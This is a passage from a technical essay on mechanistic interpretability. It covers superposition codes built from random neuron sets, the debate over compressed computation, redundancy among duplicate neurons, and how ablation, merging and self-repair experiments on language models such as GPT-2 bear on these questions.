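Redundancy uses up some of this room. If no two sets of $S$ neurons may share more than one neuron, each pair of neurons can occur together in only one set, so the number of sets is at most

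$$\frac{n(n-1)}{S(S-1)} .$$

With 1,000 neurons, the overlap rule allows up to 33,300 sets of six but only 407 sets of 50. Random sets of 50 avoid this limit by overlapping more. The limit also affected the design of a hand-built network in *Rotations in Superposition*. For each circuit, the network uses six pairs of neurons to signal that the circuit is active, and using more pairs would have broken the overlap rule.

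These theorems don't directly cover GPT-2. They concern features that are either present or absent, and Hänni and colleagues note that real features may take continuous values and may not all be sparse. The theorems also apply only to sufficiently large networks. In the proof for inputs with their own dimensions, the probability that a feature connects to a neuron is $(\log m)^2/\sqrt{n}$. For a GPT-2 medium layer with 4,096 neurons and as many features, this formula gives 1.08, which is too large to be a probability. The proof has generous safety margins, so a similar code could still work at this size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

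Another theorem, by Hänni and colleagues, shows that a suitable linear readout can recover all the pairwise ANDs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. In an earlier small experiment, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni trained a narrow layer on the task, then replaced its input weights with random ones and trained only the readout. The errors were comparably small, which they considered weak evidence for a similar conclusion. A neuron can thus help to distinguish rare features that no later layer uses, and such features wouldn't explain why the model keeps the neuron.

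### The compressed-computation dispute

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small network that seemed to learn such weights. It had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to output $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 sparse input features. Fixed random vectors embedded the features in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation, and suspected that it might differ subtly from computation in superposition because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than expected.

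A network that uses each neuron for one feature can compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. When a feature is present, its value is uniform between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives a mean squared error of 1/6. Only half the features are ignored, so the average over all of them is 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that its neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

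Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the improvement. The 100 random vectors are not exactly perpendicular, so each feature's output from the residual stream contains small amounts of the others. To correct for this, the neurons have to produce

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx ,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the unwanted mixing. A network can lower its loss by fitting part of $Mx$, which is linear and needs no computation in superposition.

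Bhagat and colleagues tested this by changing $M$. When they set $M$ to zero, the network's loss no longer fell below 0.083 on sparse inputs. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the mixing grew, up to a point. When they continued training a network without the mixing it had been trained with, its loss immediately returned to that of the one-neuron-per-feature solution, so the mixing had done more than help the network find a better solution. They could not fully reconstruct what the original network does. A solution they derived from $M$ alone had a similar loss profile but a higher loss.

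In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss. With the usual $L^2$ loss, the mean squared error, their network computed half of the features and ignored the others. With an $L^4$ loss, the mean fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 features about equally well. The one-neuron-per-feature solution had an $L^4$ loss about 28 times higher. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly over the features.

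The solution resembles the code of random sets. Each feature strongly activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. The large input weights average 0.34, while the rest are around −0.02. The output weights approximately invert the input weights, so the network reads each feature mainly from the neurons that the feature activates. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also transferred the activations produced by one feature to the neurons of another, for every pair of features that strongly activate the same number of neurons. The largest output was always the second feature's. The set of active neurons therefore identifies the feature, while the exact sizes of their activations matter little.

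The sets in the trained network are not quite random, however. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from artificial sets of five neurons, with only three adjustable numbers for the weights. With random sets, the loss was 1.90 times that of the trained network. The ratio fell to 1.67 when every neuron had the same number of features, and to 1.12 when the overlaps between sets were also reduced. The limit on overlaps may help explain the size of the sets. If no two sets can share more than one neuron, 50 neurons allow at most 122 sets of five but at most 81 sets of six, which is too few for 100 features.

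Borobia and colleagues found the same effect of the loss across 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons and varying feature counts and sparsity. Networks trained with an $L^4$ loss had interference within 0.02% of the lower bound, while those trained with $L^2$ had 19 to 32 times as much. The task may also matter, since *Compressed Computation: Dense Circuits in a Toy Model of the Universal-AND Problem* (2025) reports dense circuits rather than small sets of neurons.

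Language models minimise the negative log-probability of the next token, not an $L^4$ loss. For small errors in the scores, this loss grows with the square of the error, and for large errors only in proportion to it. Errors in the final scores therefore give little reason to replace rare large errors with many small ones, though errors in earlier layers might. A later neuron with a negative bias stays inactive despite many small errors, but a single large one can activate it. Linsefors and Bushnaq rely on this in their construction, and argue that networks with several layers need some protection of this kind because interference otherwise builds up. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that small networks connected each circuit to few neurons only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate interference from earlier layers. These networks had an $L^2$ loss, so noise between layers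 might encourage small sets of neurons without an unusual loss such as $L^4$.

### Multi-word expressions in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence for shared sets in language models. They tested seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, including compound words such as "social security". For each feature, they trained a classifier that could use at most $k$ neurons from one layer. A feature may have its own neuron if one neuron is enough to detect it, or may be spread over a set if several neurons work much better than one.

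They found many neurons in the early layers that respond to large collections of unrelated multi-word expressions. No single neuron identified "social security" reliably, but a few neurons together did. Recognising this expression is a case of the AND task, because the model must combine "the previous token is *social*" with "the current token is *security*". There are far too many such combinations for each to have its own neuron.

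A few unreliable neurons can be enough to detect an expression reliably. Suppose three neurons all respond to "social security", and each also responds to a random 5% of other expressions. Another expression activates all three with probability $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. A later neuron that activates only when all three do would therefore rarely respond to other expressions.

The theorem on random weights implies that the classifiers show only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues also used weight statistics to estimate where superposition is most common. Toy models in superposition have large input weights and negative biases, and this pattern is strongest in the first quarter of the Pythia models' layers. But universal neurons in GPT-2 also tend to have large weights and negative biases, and researchers expected those neurons to be monosemantic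 more often, so weight statistics alone are weak evidence of superposition.

In the middle layers, higher-level features such as "this text is Python code" seemed to have dedicated neurons, so a model may use different codes for different features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that the circuits behind language-model behaviour involve relatively few neurons, which is compatible with both dedicated neurons and small shared sets of neurons.

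### Why random sets do not produce duplicates

Random sets combine ensembling with polysemantic neurons, but their neurons don't look like duplicates. In the code with 10,000 equally frequent features, two neurons that serve the same feature have a correlation of only about 0.05. In the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, two neurons that each serve about 11 features and share one of them would have a correlation of about 0.09. A search for neurons that are active on the same inputs would miss both pairs. The near-duplicates in GPT-2, by contrast, share one feature that dominates their activity.

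Making some features more frequent is not enough to change this. Suppose 100 of the features are each present on 1% of tokens and the rest are very rare. If each feature uses a random set of 50 out of 1,000 neurons, each neuron helps represent about five of the common features. Two neurons that share one of these features usually differ in the others, so their correlation is only about 0.2.

To produce duplicates, the code has to assign the common features to separate sets of neurons. For example, it could divide 1,000 neurons into 200 groups of five and give each group one common feature. It could then assign each of 10,000 rare features to five random neurons from five different groups. Each neuron would serve one common feature and about 50 rare ones. With the frequencies from the earlier example of neurons with private features, two neurons in the same group would have a correlation of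 about 0.95.

A later layer could read both kinds of feature from this code by averaging the activations of each feature's neurons. A common feature activates all five neurons of its group but at most one neuron of any rare feature's set, so it raises the rare feature's average by no more than 0.2. A rare feature adds only 0.2 to the average of any group that contains one of its neurons. The five neurons of a group are an ensemble for their common feature, and the differences between them also help to identify rare features.

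As in the earlier example, the input weights of two neurons in a group would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. That fits with exact copies being rare in GPT-2, but not with universal neurons having unusually similar closest matches. The fit would be better if neurons responded more strongly to the common feature or responded to fewer rare ones. The toy models don't show whether training would produce this arrangement, because all their features are equally frequent.

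One could look for this code in GPT-2. If the model uses it, a token with a rare feature should activate only one neuron from a group of duplicates, along with single neurons from several other groups. The same combination should activate whenever the feature recurs.

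## What happens when similar neurons are removed or merged

A more direct way to choose between the explanations is to change a pair of similar neurons and measure what the model loses. One can delete one of the neurons or merge the two. Let A and B be similar neurons in the same layer, with activations $a_A$ and $a_B$. To merge them, one fits a line that predicts B's activation from A's over a body of text,

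$$a_B \approx \alpha + \beta a_A ,$$

then removes B, adds $\beta\, w_{\text{out}}^B$ to A's output weights and adds $\alpha\, w_{\text{out}}^B$ to the layer's output bias. On each token, the layer's output changes only by the error of this prediction times B's output weights. Deletion removes B's whole contribution, including the part that A could supply.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Effect of merging | Effect of deleting one neuron |
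|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | No loss on any input | Loss wherever the shared feature matters |
| Ensembling | Small loss wherever the shared feature matters | Larger loss in the same places |
| Rare features | Almost no average loss, but clear damage in rare contexts | Loss both in common and in rare contexts |
| Leftover from training | Almost no loss | No loss if the deleted neuron is the leftover |

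Exact copies of a neuron can be merged without changing the model's output, whether weight decay, dropout or condensation produced them, so merging can't be used to identify the cause. Researchers need to test deletion as well as merging to distinguish a copy that contributes half of the pair's combined output from a leftover that contributes nothing.

Average loss alone can't distinguish ensembling from rare features. In the earlier ensembling example, the second neuron lowered the loss by 0.025 nats at 1% of positions, or 0.00025 nats per token on average. Suppose instead that B has 25 private features, each present on 0.001% of tokens and each lowering the loss by 1 nat where it occurs. Losing them also raises the average loss by 0.00025 nats per token, but the increase is forty times as large where it occurs and falls on entirely different tokens.

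More text makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the ambiguity. A million tokens would contain about 250 occurrences of B's private features, enough to measure their average effect to within about 6% if nothing else changed. Each feature would occur only about ten times, so a researcher who read a sample of the text probably wouldn't notice what had gone wrong.

### Prunable units and redundant units

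Deleting a neuron can also make it look necessary even when another neuron is an exact copy of it. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) calls a unit prunable if the network's output hardly changes without it, and redundant if its activation is a linear combination of those of other units in its layer. The paper proves by construction that a network's units can have either property without the other.

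Take a layer with activations $u$ and output weights $\theta$, and split every unit into two copies whose output weights add up to $\theta$, so that the network's function stays the same. With weights of $\theta$ and 0, the second copy is both redundant and prunable. The weights can also be

$$\tfrac12(\theta + b) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(\theta - b)$$

for a large constant $b$. If $\theta = 1$ and $b = 9$, the copies have output weights of 5 and −4. Deleting the second copy raises the total from 1 to 5, while merging the two leaves it at 1. Conversely, a unit with an activation unlike any other and an output weight of zero is prunable but not redundant.

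Casper and colleagues measured prunability and redundancy in image classifiers and small artificial networks, at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. For prunability, they deleted random sets of units and estimated how many they could remove before 20% of the predicted labels changed. For redundancy, they counted the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) needed to explain 95% of the variance in a layer's activations, and treated any units beyond that number as redundant. In all but two cases, doubling the width more than doubled the number of such units on average.

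The variance of the initial weights affected which type of redundancy grew with network width. In one set of networks, extra width produced many more prunable units. In another set, which differed only in that variance, it produced more strongly correlated units, and Casper and colleagues would have missed much of the redundancy if they had only deleted units. Dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on these trends, which gives little support to the idea that either is the main source of redundancy, at least in image models.

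A neuron can be redundant in this sense without having a duplicate. If its activation is the sum of two others that are independent and equally variable, it is fully redundant, yet its correlation with each is only 0.71. The 5% tolerance is also too loose for rare features. In the earlier example, 50 private features account for about 5% of a neuron's variance, so a layer could lose most of its rare features and still count as well reconstructed.

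### Redundancy spread over a layer

*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* gives much larger figures for language models, classing 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet as redundant. These neurons are entries of the layers' output vectors, not MLP neurons. Each model has 9,984 of them, with 768 in each of its 12 layers and 768 in the embedding layer.

The researchers also left the models intact. They grouped entries with correlated activations, kept one random entry from each group, and trained new classifiers on those entries for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. On average, these classifiers were as accurate as those trained on all 9,984 entries. The grouping threshold was loose, allowing entries with a correlation of only about 0.3 into the same group. Some similarity between layers is also expected, because each layer adds to a running vector, so an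 entry resembles the same entry one layer earlier.

The paper's other well-known figure, that at least 92% of neurons can be removed for a given task, comes from keeping only the neurons most useful for that task. Depending on the task, 10 to 750 neurons were enough to keep 97% of the full accuracy. The removed neurons include some that are irrelevant to the task but don't duplicate any other neuron. For example, a neuron that helps a model predict chemical names may be useless for judging whether a film review is positive.

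Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that the neurons to keep can be chosen at random. They trained classifiers on random subsets of the last hidden layer of image models. With 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons in a ResNet50, accuracy on the CIFAR10 photographs was within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy. Above a certain size, a random subset of $k$ neurons did about as well as the layer's top $k$ principal components.

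Training the models with a penalty on correlations between neurons did not change this. A layer can therefore be highly redundant even if no two of its neurons are alike, much as in the clones Doimo and colleagues described. How many neurons can be dropped depends on the task. While keeping 90% of the full accuracy, Nanda and colleagues could drop 90% of the ResNet50 neurons for CIFAR10, but only 20% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. They also warn that dropping neurons harms some classes more than others, which an average over classes would hide.

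### Merging in current language models

In *DOTRESIZE*, Verma, Murray and Duh (2026) merged units in five Llama, Mistral and Phi models to shrink them without further training. They chose which units to keep by the typical size of their activations. They then compared every unit's activations with those of the kept units on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, and used optimal transport to distribute the original units over the kept ones. Optimal transport finds the assignment with the lowest total distance, and an added entropy term lets several units contribute to each kept one. Finally, they multiplied the neighbouring weight matrices by this assignment and its approximate inverse.

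The table compares merging with simply deleting the same units. It gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss in nats, on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | 20% deleted | 20% merged | 30% deleted | 30% merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 29.33 | 16.57 | 108.23 | 36.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.81 | 12.72 | 9.74 | 86.48 | 32.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.32 | 15.68 | 10.08 | 43.42 | 20.26 |
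| Phi-4 | 6.46 | 14.07 | 11.07 | 66.48 | 29.79 |

Merging did less damage than deletion in every case, but the damage was still substantial. Merging 20% of the units raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.98 nats, compared with 1.55 for deletion. If a fifth of the units had been close duplicates of the others, merging them would have barely raised the loss.

The merged units are dimensions of the residual stream, however. The method keeps every MLP neuron, with somewhat fewer entries in its input and output weight vectors, so the results are not evidence for or against duplication among MLP neurons. The residual stream's coordinates also have no special status, and the method worked much better after Verma and colleagues rotated the stream onto its principal components. Merging 20% of the dimensions then gave Llama-3.1-8B a perplexity of 10.24, compared with 11.25 for SliceGPT, an existing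 method that deletes the least variable components. For the other four models, the two methods' perplexities differed by no more than about 0.2 at the same 20% reduction.

The study also shows that a single measure can understate the damage to a model. After the rotation and the 20% merge, Phi-4 kept 98% of its average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, but its loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.18 nats. Rare features would be even harder to notice, because a feature that occurs on 0.001% of tokens would appear only two or three times in the roughly 262,000 tokens used to determine the merging.

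### Removing universal neurons from GPT-2

Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of universal neurons to zero in the five GPT-2 small models and measured the change in loss and predicted probabilities. Removing all the universal neurons, about 5% of the total, substantially worsened the models' performance at all three checkpoints. When they removed the universal neurons from one layer at a time, those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. That layer also contains many of the duplicated unigram neurons.

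The comparison with other neurons is harder to interpret. The paper reports that removing "all non-universal neurons" hardly changed the predictions. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small makes nearly the same predictions without about 94% of its MLP neurons. That is hard to believe, so the control group was probably much smaller.

The experiment can't show whether the model needs each universal neuron, because removing all of them also removes most groups of duplicates entirely. If five neurons respond to "on" and one would be enough, removing all five does as much damage as it would if all five were necessary. Testing this would require keeping one neuron from each group and rescaling its output.

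### Self-repair

Removing a single neuron can make it seem dispensable even if the model uses it, because later parts of the model may change their output in response. Researchers call this change self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how later layers compensate for a disrupted layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt. On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured how much each layer directly raised the score of the model's top-scoring next token before and after the replacement. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary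 for this compensation.

Self-repair doesn't require a duplicate. Suppose a component adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If the component is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found neurons of this kind when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They suggest these may be related to the suppression neurons found in GPT-2. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

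The final normalisation can make up for part of the loss even if no other component reacts. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales by which it divides the residual stream before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct contribution, the score of a token changes by

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE} .$$

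Suppose the token's logit is 15 and the component contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the component shrinks the residual stream by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, a drop of less than half the component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate, with some caution, that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. The effect could also matter for universal neurons, since neurons with large output weights can change the length of the residual stream considerably.

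The word "repair" suggests a backup that switches on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components work against the ablated one all the time, and that ablation only releases them. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then set these neurons to a range of values. If a neuron's activation on a statement and on its opposite have midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta$ (the opposite's minus the statement's), setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

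$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta} .$$

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, 0 carries no information about the answer, and −1 is the activation for the opposite statement. As the dose $\lambda$ changed, a later component's contribution followed a straight line, $E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$, where $\mathrm{own}$ is the part that doesn't depend on $\lambda$. If compensation came from a backup, the contribution should instead have stayed flat until the signal became weak enough and then risen. Of 81 later components, mostly chosen for their output weights and not for their reaction to ablation, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The result concerns one narrow task, although Ahmad and colleagues also found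 the pattern in seven of the ten attention heads they could test in GPT-2 small.

The dose scale also shows why setting a neuron to zero can fail to remove its signal. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, zero is a dose of −2 on true statements and 2 on false ones, so zeroing the neuron gives the model a signal for "false" that is twice as strong as normal. This is less of a problem for universal neurons, which are close to zero whenever their feature is absent.

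In many newer models, each layer's output partly cancels the previous layer's, even when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the outputs of neighbouring layers in five of seven model families, but no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi. Anyone repeating the experiments on duplicate neurons in a Llama or Mistral model will therefore have to account for a source of compensation that GPT-2 seems to lack.

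### Removing both neurons

Researchers can look for hidden substitutes by removing components together. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads, which are attention heads that copy a name into the prediction when the three primary heads that usually do so are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 non-primary heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. The probability that a backup head ranked above a non-backup head was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking the heads by how much this effect grew after the three primary heads were removed increased the probability to 0.94.

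Removing neurons separately and then together could reveal whether they substitute for each other, but the loss can rise disproportionately even when they don't. Suppose two unrelated neurons each add 1 to the log-odds of the correct token, which are 4 in the intact model. Removing one raises the loss by 0.030 nats, and removing both raises it by 0.109, more than three times as much. This happens because the loss rises faster as the log-odds fall, not because either neuron compensates for the other. Measuring the change in log-odds avoids this confusion, as does comparing the pair with unrelated neurons that have equally large individual effects.

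Removing a neuron doesn't change the activations of other neurons in the same layer, because they don't receive its output. If removing one of two duplicates in the same layer does little harm, its contribution may have been unimportant, the other's contribution may already have been enough, or later layers may have compensated. Removing both helps distinguish these cases, but it can't show whether the two neurons serve different rare features.

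### Merging matched duplicates

Merging is better suited to that question. On tokens that activate both neurons, neuron A takes over B's contribution, so the layer's output hardly changes and later layers have little to react to. The output changes substantially only where the two neurons differ.

The test would use pairs of neurons from the same layer of GPT-2 whose activations are highly correlated over a large body of text. After merging a pair, one would run the model on new text and measure the loss separately on tokens where both original neurons are strongly active, only one is, or neither is. Merging should not raise the loss anywhere if the neurons are exact copies, but it should raise the loss across the ordinary contexts of their shared feature if they form an ensemble.

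If the neurons have separate rare features, most of the damage should fall on tokens where only one neuron is strongly active. The model loses B's contribution where B's rare features occur and mistakenly receives B's output where A's occur. An ensemble could also have such tokens, because interference sometimes activates only one member. Grouping the tokens, as suggested earlier for comparing duplicates, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the neurons have separate rare features, the loss should rise in the same way whenever one of those features recurs.

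None of the studies above measures this. Nandan and colleagues removed universal neurons together and reported average effects. Verma and colleagues merged dimensions of the residual stream and reported perplexity and benchmark accuracy.

Three controls would make the result easier to interpret. Adding a random vector of the same length as the merging error, at the same tokens, would show how much damage any disturbance of that size causes. Holding the final normalisation at its original scale would remove one source of self-repair. The third control would fit the merged neuron's input weights, bias and output weights to the pair's combined output, since A's input weights may not be the best ones for a single neuron. Any loss that remained after fitting would be a better estimate of what the model gains from having two neurons.
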